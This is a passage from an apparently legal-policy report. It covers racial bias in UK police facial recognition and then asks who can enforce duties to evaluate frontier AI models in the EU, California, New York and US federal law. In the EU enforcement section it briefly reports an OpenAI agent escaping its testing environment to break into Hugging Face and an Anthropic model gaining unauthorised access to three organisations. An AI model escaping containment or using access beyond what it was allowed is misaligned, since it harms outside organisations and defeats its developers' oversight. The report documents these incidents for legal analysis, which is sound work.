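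A claimant would have to argue that the police had not been rigorous. The fall from 56% to 14% was in possible matches, both correct and incorrect. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 of every 99 correct matches. The police probably lost a larger share, because the volunteers' photographs were good and a blurred picture from a doorbell camera would score lower. But some of the matches they lost must have been wrong, and losing those was an improvement. The police could have estimated how many of the lost matches were correct by checking how many past matches confirmed by investigators scored below the higher threshold. If nobody did this, the police were weighing the bias against a benefit they had not measured.

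The Home Office's main answer is that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every match. The Court of Appeal dismissed a similar answer in Bridges because human checks could not reveal whether the force's software was biased. The answer is stronger here because the police already know about the bias and are relying on the checks to limit the harm, but they would still need some evidence that the checks work. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, but nobody knows how many innocent people officers had questioned. Liberty Investigates later described a man whom police arrested for a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited. Retrospective facial recognition had wrongly matched him with another person of South Asian heritage, though Liberty Investigates does not say that the software was the national database's.

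The duty also applies to each force separately, and a chief constable cannot delegate it to the NPCC. A force that went back to the lower threshold without considering the bias would be in breach even if the national decision was sound. Choosing a threshold is the kind of specific decision a claimant needs to identify after the Enfield ruling.

Pete Fussey, the sociologist who criticised the Met's claims about the 2023 study, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding rights and "unlikely to withstand legal scrutiny". His prediction fits a claim for indirect discrimination better than one under the equality duty. In a discrimination claim, the police would have to show that using the lower threshold was a proportionate way of catching offenders. A judge would have to consider the result as well as the process, and could ask why a middle setting would not be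 enough. The laboratory's figures would help the claimant, although the police could object that the test did not use the real database.

No court has ruled on any of this, largely because outsiders did not know about it. The usual three-month limit for challenging the October 2024 decision expired in January 2025, but the government did not publish the test results until 4 December 2025. A claimant could argue that the police were still using the lower setting, or ask a judge to extend the time limit. But the strongest claims belong to people whose custody photographs came up as wrong matches, and they cannot learn of the match unless an officer contacts them. Even if a claimant succeeded, the court might refuse a remedy under the rule about outcomes that would have been the same anyway, because the police have already shown that they would carry on.

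### The regulator finds out

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, could have acted without waiting for a claimant, but it had not known about the bias either. Deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), issued the day after the results came out, that her office had learned of the bias only the week before. She called this disappointing, given how regularly the ICO dealt with the Home Office and the police, and asked the Home Office for "urgent clarity".

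The Home Office responded to the test results by asking the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the database. The police reissued their training and guidance, and the NPCC updated its equality assessments. The government had also bought a new algorithm, which it said could run at settings with no significant demographic variation. The old software could do that too, at least for false matches, if the police set the threshold at 0.85. The new algorithm will be an improvement only if it finds enough suspects at a fair setting that the police are willing to use that setting.

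The Home Office expected to start operational tests of the new algorithm in early 2026. In November 2026 it announced that forces would be able to roll the algorithm out "from next year", so the replacement was still not in general use more than two years after the police chiefs learned of the bias. The Home Office also described the new algorithm as "without bias", which goes further than its earlier claim about certain settings. Later that month a parliamentary committee opened an inquiry into police technology. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) notes that separate attempts to modernise the whole database had failed to meet acceptable standards of time, cost and quality.

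### Essex and its supplier's figures

Essex Police responded to evidence of bias by switching off its live facial recognition cameras. The force had been using them since August 2024, with software from the Israeli company Corsight. Before buying the software, it had asked the supplier for independent test results, and it relied on them in its equality impact assessment.

Big Brother Watch obtained an earlier version of the assessment through a freedom of information request, and in May 2025 alleged that the force had probably breached the equality duty. According to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, experts called the document "incoherent" and complained that it relied on tests of different algorithms. The American standards agency NIST had no information to support the accuracy figures Corsight attributed to it, or the company's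 claim that its algorithm was essentially the least biased.

The force repeated the claim in a later version. Detective Superintendent Stephen Jennings, who authorises its deployments, sets out the supplier's figures in the February 2026 update (Jennings (2026), in *Equality impact assessment*). They give the rate at which the software wrongly judges two photographs to show the same person. The rate was 0.0011 for Black women and 0.0005 for white women, the highest and lowest of four groups. Subtracting one from the other gives what Jennings calls the "bias differential":

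0.0011 − 0.0005 = 0.0006

The software made false matches for Black women more than twice as often as for white women, although the difference between the two rates was only 0.0006. Rates of 0.0007 and 0.0001 would give the same difference, even though one is seven times the other. Subtracting one rate from the other makes almost any software look fair if its error rates are low enough. The figures also describe comparisons between pairs of photographs, whereas the police compare everyone in a crowd with everyone on a watchlist.

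The force ran its own small test in July 2024, using police officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities. It found no false positives at a threshold of 45 and concluded that this setting was safe, but chose 55 for its deployments to be more cautious. The National Physical Laboratory later found significant differences between groups at 50 and below, with Black women worst affected.

By February 2026 the force had recorded four false alerts among about 2.6 million faces. Three came within nine days in August 2025. One of these involved a watchlist image of very poor quality, and another scored 55.19, barely above the threshold. The third, which involved a side-on photograph of a missing child, scored 75.46. No false alert in the laboratory's test scored above 61, so the child's case shows that a high threshold does not rule out mistakes.

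Four false alerts is far fewer than the 50 or so that the laboratory's results would imply. The laboratory expected about one false alert for every 57,000 people with 1,800 images on the watchlist, and Essex uses about 2,000 images on average. The crowds in Essex may contain fewer of the people the software tends to misidentify, and the laboratory's rate is based on only seven false alerts. The force may also have counted only the mistakes that led officers to approach someone. Its analysis of the first false alert, in Southend, describes such an approach.

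The force stopped using its cameras on 26 August 2025. Jennings attributes the pause to the three false alerts in one part of his assessment, but in another he lists it among the responses to a University of Cambridge study. In a separate explanation of its testing, Essex Police mentions only the study. The public learned of the pause in March 2026 from an audit in which the ICO told the force to reduce the risks before resuming.

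### Why the two tests disagreed

The force had helped commission two tests of Corsight's software. In one, in February 2025, the Cambridge researchers sent 188 actors, some of them on a watchlist, past police vans in Chelmsford. In the other, the National Physical Laboratory ran the software on the video it had recorded for the 2023 study.

| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
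| Participants | 188 actors | 401 volunteers |
| Conditions | Live police cameras in Chelmsford | Recorded video from London and Cardiff |
| People on the list recognised | About half | 89% |
| Black and white participants | Black participants recognised about 10 percentage points more often | 91% of Black and 88% of white participants recognised |
| Statistically significant? | Yes | No |

Judging by the recognition rates, conditions on the street seem to have mattered more than anything else. The same company's software found almost everyone in the laboratory's test, which used good summer footage, but missed half the people in the Cambridge researchers' test of the police's actual equipment. The camera's angle, the light and the number of people blocking the view can all affect the result. Even within the laboratory's recordings, the rate ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to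 93% at Piccadilly Circus, a slightly wider range than the one between demographic groups.

Poor conditions can also make a difference between groups easier to see. If the software recognises nearly everyone, recognition rates can't differ much between groups. Once it starts to miss people, a small advantage in how clearly it reads some faces can become a large difference in who gets recognised. The software may also have changed between the tests, since Corsight releases new versions.

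The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look. Both tests found that the software recognised Black men most often. In the laboratory's test the rate was 94.3% for Black men and 86.5% for white men, the lowest of the six groups. The laboratory compared all six groups at once and calculated a 15% probability of seeing differences this large by chance. Comparing just the highest and lowest, using the laboratory's margins of error, gives a different impression:

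(94.3 − 86.5) ÷ √(1.4² + 2.1²) ≈ 3.1

A gap of 3.1 standard errors would arise by chance about once in 500 comparisons. Choosing the two most extreme groups after seeing the results makes the gap look more significant than it is, but multiplying by the 15 possible pairs still gives a probability of only about 3%. This calculation is rough, and part of the gap arose because more Black volunteers attended on the day with the best recognition rate. Still, the laboratory's result is weak evidence against the Cambridge finding.

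The bias in Essex also differs from the one in the national database because it mainly concerns correct matches. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, pointed out that Black offenders who walked past the cameras were more likely to be caught than other offenders. Enforcing the law more effectively against one group than another is a form of unequal treatment, even when every match is correct. Some people will still find this less troubling than stopping the innocent, since everyone on the list is there for a reason. The list can also include missing people, who are less likely to be found if they are not Black.

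Jennings says that the Cambridge study found no disparity in wrong identifications, although four of the six people misidentified were Black. Jennings's summary may describe only the results at a threshold of 55, but anyone relying on it would miss the researchers' warning.

### What the duty required of Essex

The force was probably in breach of the equality duty when it first deployed the cameras. Jennings describes the duty as making reasonable efforts to obtain the supplier's test results, but Bridges requires more. The police have to satisfy themselves about the software, either directly or through independent verification. The force could easily have compared Corsight's claims with what NIST had published. Its trial with police officers counts in its favour, but it was too limited to reveal much about bias.

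By March 2026, when the force decided to resume, its position was much stronger. It had commissioned two independent tests, stopped using the cameras, and asked the supplier to improve the software. It had also consulted an ethics committee, which told it not to favour one test over the other. Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, advised against setting the threshold below 50 without an exceptional need. He also advised against going above 55, because the police would then miss more offenders. The force kept its original threshold of 55.

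A claimant could still point to weaknesses. The force normally keeps no record of the ethnic make-up of its watchlists, although this affects who is likely to be wrongly matched. It says past deployments show no disparity, but it looked only at people who set off an alert, which is the same flaw as in Edgell's analysis of 290 alerts in South Wales. Taylor's advice about lowering the threshold to 51 also seems to use error rates for a watchlist of 180,000 images. He warned that an extra 0.23% of people would set off false alerts, but with Essex's usual 2,000 images the increase would be about 3 people in 100,000. Keeping the higher threshold was probably right anyway, because of the bias at 50, but a judge who checked only whether the force had taken expert advice would not notice the problem with the error rates.

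No court ruled on Big Brother Watch's allegation. The force stopped its deployments three months after the allegation became public, and a judge would have had little reason to rule on an assessment that the force was already replacing. By the time the public learned of the pause, the force had its test results and was ready to resume. A claimant could still have sought a declaration about 2024, but the court would have been telling the force to do something it had already done.

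### Could the law set a limit on bias?

An obvious response to both cases is for Parliament to stop leaving the decision to the police. A statute could forbid them to use software whose error rates differ too much between groups. Under such a statute, the police chiefs could not have lowered the threshold merely because forces wanted more leads.

Such a rule could work like the laboratory's method for judging Corsight's software, which applied the College of Policing's limit of one false alert per 1,000 people (0.1%) to the worst-affected group instead of the whole crowd. At a threshold of 50 with 18,000 images on the watchlist, the expected rate for Black women was 0.267%, so the software failed. With 1,800 images, the rate was 0.027% and it passed. A rule like this is easy to check, and its result depends on how the police use the software.

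It also allows very unequal treatment as long as errors are rare. At a threshold of 45 with the shorter watchlist, the software would still comply, although in the test it wrongly matched 5% of Black women's passes and none of white women's. A cap on the ratio between groups' error rates would catch this, but the ratio is unreliable when there are few errors, and it can improve when the software gets worse for everyone, as the results for the national database show. Parliament could require a cap on the rate for each group and a test large enough to detect a serious difference. It would also need separate limits for live and retrospective recognition, because a wrong match on an operator's screen does less immediate harm than a stop in the street.

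Fixed limits may be out of date within a few years, and a strict one could keep the police from using software that would have found a missing child. Letting a regulator set the limits would make them easier to revise, but they would be useful only if the police had to obey them.

### The government's plan

The government has chosen to create a regulator. It opened a consultation on 4 December 2025, the day it published the test of the national database. In its consultation paper, the Home Office proposed specific rules and testing protocols to guard against bias, and an oversight body to set standards and investigate misuse. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch's argument that a government serious about consulting would have halted police use in the meantime. In January 2026, before the consultation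 closed, ministers instead announced that they would increase the number of camera vans from 10 to 50.

In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), its response of 4 November 2026, the government promised a statute containing specific powers and obligations for the police and other public bodies. A new independent body would take over the work of existing regulators, monitor compliance and enforce standards. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) adds that, under the plan, public bodies should properly evaluate their systems, base them on sound science and keep them under review. The government intends to put the framework in its Police Reform Bill, which it had not yet laid before Parliament by mid-November.

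The Home Office's announcement of the plan goes further on bias, promising independent testing that would cover age, gender and race. The watchdog could seek an injunction against a force in extreme cases. The government will write a code of practice with the new regulator, and a separate one for businesses. The law would also restrict live facial recognition to places where officers believe wanted people could be present. The Met's policy in Thompson did not always require this.

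A statutory requirement to test would remove most of the argument over what "reasonable steps" means. A force like Essex could no longer rely on its supplier's figures at first and commission an independent test later. But the announcement does not commit the government to a maximum difference between groups, or require a force to stop using a system if a test finds bias. The bill or the code could include these rules. Without them, the new duty would still cover only process, and a force could meet it while continuing to use a system it had found to be biased.

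William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, had warned in his *BSCC Response to Home Office Consultation* that self-regulation and voluntary standards could not be relied on to protect human rights. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the government's plan but listed several gaps. He wanted to know which safeguards would be in the Act and which in the code, who would decide whether a technology was acceptable, and whether the new body would have enough money and expertise. These gaps matter to cases like the national database, because a regulator that could only recommend a higher threshold might just as easily have failed to persuade the police chiefs in 2024.

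Civil liberties groups had been asking for legislation for years. In May, before the government published its detailed response, Liberty (2026) welcomed the commitment to a legal framework and called for clear rules and rigorous oversight. It also said the safeguards should have existed before the cameras reached town centres. In June digital rights groups sent the Home Office a list of protections they considered the "minimum, necessary", according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026). JUSTICE (2026), a legal reform charity, wanted the law to cover tools that profile people as well as those that identify them, and to apply to every public body engaged in law enforcement, including the tax and benefits departments.

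PROBabLE Futures' *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement* (2026) proposed the stricter approach of making specified uses of the technology an offence unless the police had met the legal requirements, following the structure of the law on intercepting communications. This would reverse the present position, in which the police may generally use a system until someone persuades a court that they have broken the law. It would also give individual officers a strong reason to check that a test existed. However, a criminal conviction would be a severe penalty for a mistake in the paperwork, and prosecutors might hesitate to bring a case over a disputed error rate.

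The bill's most useful provision might be requiring the police to send every test result to the regulator as soon as they receive it. A duty to test would not have changed the decision about the national database, because the Home Office had already commissioned an independent test, and the police chiefs had acted on it before reversing their decision. They could do this quietly because neither the ICO nor the public knew about the results. If a regulator had received the figures in September 2024, it could have asked which of the lost leads were genuine and, if the answer was unsatisfactory, gone to court soon after the decision.

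## Who can enforce duties to evaluate frontier models

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to evaluate their most capable AI models. California's attorney general can also take developers to court, and New York's will be able to from January 2027. These laws apply to the companies that build the models, and none of them expressly lets a member of the public sue over a missing or inadequate evaluation.

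| Law | Developer's main duty | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Private claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods and reduce systemic risks | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No express right, though consumer bodies might try |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise risk assessments | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | Safety staff can sue over retaliation |
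| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |

### Europe's duty to evaluate

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities or reach could seriously harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society across the EU. Developers must evaluate these models using standardised methods "reflecting the state of the art", including documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

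The Article 55 duty is more demanding than the equality duty in Bridges, which would have let South Wales Police carry on after finding bias. A model developer could breach Article 55 by using outdated methods, and it must act on the risks it finds. However, experts have not agreed on standard methods of testing for many dangerous capabilities, so it may be hard to say when a test falls short. Until an official European standard exists, developers can show compliance by following a code of practice. A developer that does not follow the code must satisfy the Commission that its own approach is adequate.

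Most relevant developers have signed the code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission's AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions. If these fail, it can demand information, test the model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, or have the model withdrawn. Under *Article 101*, it can also fine a developer for an intentional or negligent breach.

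The European Commission's testers can get far more access than anyone had to NEC's software in Bridges. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), they may ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and any access that the developer gives its own employees. They can also make the developer switch off its logs so that the developer cannot watch the tests. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market on a provisional finding that the developer has broken the law. It can do this without going to court first, although the developer can challenge the decision there afterwards. In Buenos Aires, the cameras were switched off only after a lawsuit.

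Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of the most advanced models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) then reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient.

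Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. On this reading, the Act would not restrict how a developer tests an unreleased model, even if the test endangers other people. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use, which suggests that lawmakers meant to cover at least some of what happens before release. Supporters of the exemption could answer that "development" applies only once a model has reached the market, when the developer must account for how it was built. This question matters a great deal for evaluations done before release.

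### Who can complain in Europe

Members of the public have little influence over this process. *Article 85* of the AI Act lets anyone complain to a national authority about a breach, but according to *Recital 162*, the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models. National authorities can ask the Commission to investigate in some circumstances, so a complaint might reach it indirectly. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that the public cannot use the Commission's own complaints form for breaches of Articles 53 to 55.

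Only "downstream providers", companies that build products on someone else's model, have a formal right to complain about a missing evaluation. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires them to identify themselves and support the allegation with enough information for the Commission to assess it. PPC Land adds that the developer may later see the file. A small software company may hesitate to accuse the supplier its product depends on. The developer's staff can report a missing evaluation anonymously through a separate whistleblower form, and they are more likely to know what the developer failed to test.

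Consumer organisations may be able to go to court themselves. Article 110 of the AI Act adds the Act to the laws covered by the EU's Representative Actions Directive, which lets approved bodies seek injunctions and compensation for consumers, as Simmons & Simmons' *AI x Dispute Resolution* explains. Ireland, where several AI companies have their European headquarters, has approved three such bodies, including the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. In May 2025 the Irish High Court let the council bring the country's first such case, about online advertising, according to Matheson's *The Representative Actions Directive and the Rise of Artificial Intelligence*.

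A consumer body could argue that a developer had sold the public a model without the evaluation that Article 55 requires. The developer would reply that the Act leaves enforcement to the Commission, and that Article 55 protects society at large rather than consumers in particular. Even if a judge rejected both arguments, the consumer body would have to prove, without the Commission's access to the model, that the evaluation was inadequate. Its case would be strongest if the developer had run no relevant test at all, as in Bridges.

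### California enforces the developer's own promises

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it, but doesn't prescribe any tests. The framework has to describe how the developer decides whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, how it uses outside assessors and how it reviews the results before release. By the time it releases a model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. These duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

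The duty to run a particular test therefore depends on what the developer has promised. If its framework commits it to a month of testing for biological weapons risks and it stops after a week, the attorney general can sue. If the framework promises only "appropriate" testing, the attorney general has much less to enforce. The developer can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. The Met is in a similar position after Thompson, because it wrote the policy that claimants can now use against it.

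The law is also confined to extreme events. A "catastrophic risk" is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight;
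- a model evading its developer's or user's control.

A developer could breach no part of SB 53 by failing to check whether its chatbot encourages one person to harm themselves.

Only the attorney general can recover the penalty. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the final maximum is $1 million, which is small for the largest developers. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion earns that much in about 26 minutes, and the EU could fine it up to $600 million. California can impose a penalty for each violation, and a public finding that a developer broke its safety promises might drive customers away, but the fine alone would rarely justify delaying a valuable release.

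The attorney general also has to find out that something went wrong. Developers can redact trade secrets and security information from what they publish. Every three months they send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risks from using models internally, but the public cannot obtain these summaries under California's records law. SB 53 therefore relies heavily on employees who work on the gravest risks. They can report a danger or a breach to the attorney general, and can sue if the company retaliates. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the company's action against them, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. A judge in such a case might have to consider whether the employee had good reason to believe that the company had skipped a promised test. The court could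 protect the employee's job, but it would not decide whether the company must run the test.

### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle much the same subjects. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The act does not bind anyone until it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

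New York's legislature had passed a tougher version of the RAISE Act, which would have required annual reviews, as well as safety protocols before release, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the final text dropped third-party audits and protection for whistleblowers. Outsiders will therefore find it harder to learn of a breach than they would in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* confirms that private people cannot sue under the Act.

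Still, New York's attorney general may be able to obtain more than a fine, because courts may also grant injunctions and declarations, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). A judge could then order a developer to carry out an assessment it had promised but not done, which would be closer to the Buenos Aires order than anything in SB 53's penalty section. The Act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that the office can make rules. If those rules can cover the content of an assessment, the office could give developers less freedom to set their own standards.

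### The White House Accord

Federal policy relies on voluntary arrangements. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, as a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose auditors before they know the standards they will be audited against.

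A court could not fine a company simply for breaking a voluntary commitment. If the Accord were a binding contract, the government might enforce it, but outsiders would struggle to do so. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let a county sue drug manufacturers over pricing agreements they had signed with the federal government, even though the county's clinics were among those meant to benefit. A person worried about an untested AI model would have a weaker claim than the county did.

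The commitments could have legal consequences if a company lied about keeping them. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer falsely announced that an auditor had approved its controls, California's attorney general could sue. A developer could avoid that claim by openly abandoning the Accord.

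### A voluntary framework that works like licensing

The other federal arrangement concerns access to models before release. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, directs the national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and design a framework for developers to submit unreleased models voluntarily, according to Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The review lasts up to 30 days. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* reports that an earlier draft would have allowed 90.

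It soon became doubtful that testing was voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had made much the same argument in June, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* agrees. A developer that expects the government to block its model has a strong reason to accept a test that no law requires.

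This informal pressure may lead to more testing before release than the state laws do, and it is very difficult to challenge. An ordinary licensing statute would set criteria, and a court could check whether the agency had applied them. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the administration instead relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rules. When a company "voluntarily" limits a release, there may be no formal decision for a judge to review. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act. A developer could still bring a constitutional claim, but it would be suing a government whose goodwill it needs for its next release.

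Members of the public could not use the order to demand a test either. Executive orders normally include a clause stating that they create no rights enforceable in court. If the government approved a model after a careless review, or decided not to review it, an outsider would have no statute to rely on.

The administration finalised the framework in August without publishing it, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in November that officials were still refusing to release details. Someone who requests the documents under the Freedom of Information Act can sue if an agency withholds them. The government can lawfully withhold classified material and companies' trade secrets, which would probably include the cyber test and its results. A lawsuit has a better chance of revealing unclassified procedures, such as who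 decides whether a model needs a review and what happens when a company refuses one. These could show whether the framework is voluntary in practice, but releasing them would not give the public a way to enforce it.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress could replace these arrangements with a statutory duty. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

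- Representative Lori Trahan's revised **FRONTIER Act** contains no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's **MONITOR Act** would require a developer to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The **SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. It would also let the government require limits on how quickly capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

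The MONITOR Act would bring frontier models closest to judicial review. If a federal agency had to approve each release, it would have to base each decision on some evidence. Unless Congress ruled out judicial review, a court could ask whether the agency had considered serious criticism of the evaluation, as the judges did with the cement plant measurements in *Portland Cement*. But a developer whose model the agency rejected could easily show injury, while someone who feared that an approved model was dangerous would struggle to establish standing. Courts might therefore hear more complaints that the tests were too strict than that they were too weak.

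The liability rule in the SAFE AI draft would give injured people a reason to sue, and they would not have to judge the quality of a test. Suppose a model being used for routine office work hacks another company. If the developer is liable for the damage regardless of its precautions, the victim would not have to prove that a better evaluation would have prevented the attack. The developer would also have a financial reason to find the problem before it causes damage. That incentive weakens for the worst disasters, because no company can pay more than it owns.

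### Forcing a regulator to act

Because a regulator is a public body, someone could seek judicial review of its failure to enforce the law instead of suing a developer. American courts make this difficult. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the unapproved use of drugs in lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action, partly because agencies must decide how to use limited staff and money. Courts are similarly reluctant to tell a state's attorney general whom to sue.

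A narrower claim could succeed where a statute leaves the official no choice. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services "shall" review developers' reports of critical safety incidents, and from January 2027 it must publish an anonymised summary of them every year. New York's new office has similar obligations, and its first annual report is due in 2028. If either office simply failed to do this, a judge could order it to comply. The order would give the public some information about incidents, but it would not require any developer to test a model.

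In the EU, a private claimant who sues the Commission for failing to act must show that the Commission owed it a decision. In competition law, if the Commission rejects a company's formal complaint, it must give reasons, and the company can challenge the rejection in court. Downstream providers have weaker rights under the Commission's procedure for AI models. If the Commission opens proceedings after a provider complains, it must let the provider comment before closing them, but a provider whose complaint never leads to proceedings does not have this right.

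The Commission's limited resources would also be an obstacle for a claimant. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Judges generally let regulators choose their priorities, and an understaffed regulator can give a plausible reason for not pursuing a complaint.

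### Safety promises as consumer claims

A customer might sue a developer for misdescribing its testing. Only the Federal Trade Commission can enforce the federal ban on deceptive business practices, but many states let customers sue over such practices.

California's Unfair Competition Law may let private claimants sue over breaches of SB 53, even though only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under it. The Unfair Competition Law allows people who have lost money or property to sue over unlawful business practices. Californian courts have let claimants rely on breaches of statutes they could not enforce directly, as long as the legislature had not barred such claims. SB 53 reserves only the civil penalty for the attorney general, and states that it does not limit rights or remedies under existing law. A customer could therefore seek a refund and an injunction by arguing that the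 developer sold a subscription while ignoring its own safety framework.

The developer would argue that the legislature chose one enforcer and did not want thousands of customers to take over enforcement. The wording seems to favour the customer, but the customer must have lost money because of the breach, for instance by paying for a product after relying on a false claim about testing. Someone who has never used the model but fears a catastrophe has no such loss. Terms of service that send disputes to private arbitration could also keep customers' claims out of court.

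### Raine v. OpenAI and the adequacy of testing

A claimant can sue a developer for negligence even if no statute requires the developer to evaluate its models. The claimant has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused an injury. Inadequate testing can be evidence of that failure. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who took his own life after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing for its GPT-4o model into one week to release the model before a competitor's product. In its November 2025 response, OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed misuse of ChatGPT.

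The claim challenges the quality of an evaluation. The parents' lawyers can seek internal documents about what OpenAI planned to test, what it left out and who approved the release. Experts can then say whether a careful developer would have done more. Their opinions would be central to the case, unlike the expert evidence that the judges refused in Thompson.

The parents also asked for an injunction that would include regular audits by an independent monitor. If a court granted it, a private lawsuit would have created a continuing duty to check a model's safety. If the court awarded only damages, the company could choose how to avoid another claim, whether by testing more, restricting teenagers' access or adding a warning.

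Causation is likely to be the hardest part of such a case. Besides proving that the developer cut its tests short, the claimant must connect the missing tests to the injury by showing that a proper test would probably have revealed the danger and that a reasonable company would then have changed the product. Short tests with simulated users might miss a problem that develops over months of conversation. The developer could then argue that more tests of the same kind would have made no difference, and the claimant could reply that the developer should have run longer tests.

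Settlements can prevent a court from answering these questions. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed Megan Garcia to pursue negligence and product liability claims against Character Technologies, whose chatbot her son had used before his death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The settlement may have served the family better than a trial would have, but other developers learned little about how much testing the law requires.

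State safety laws could make later negligence claims easier. A jury could compare a developer's conduct with its published framework. A claimant could also quote SB 53's finding that public safety depends partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. Following industry practice would not always protect a developer. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their boats lacked working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugs carried them. The court reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

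Negligence law is a poor way to enforce pre-release tests for catastrophic risks, because someone normally has to suffer harm before there is a claim. The possibility that an unevaluated model could help to make a weapon does not entitle anyone to damages. The organisations that were hacked last summer are better placed to sue, because they can point to an actual intrusion. They would still have to prove their losses, and courts often restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses.

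### When developers challenge the duty

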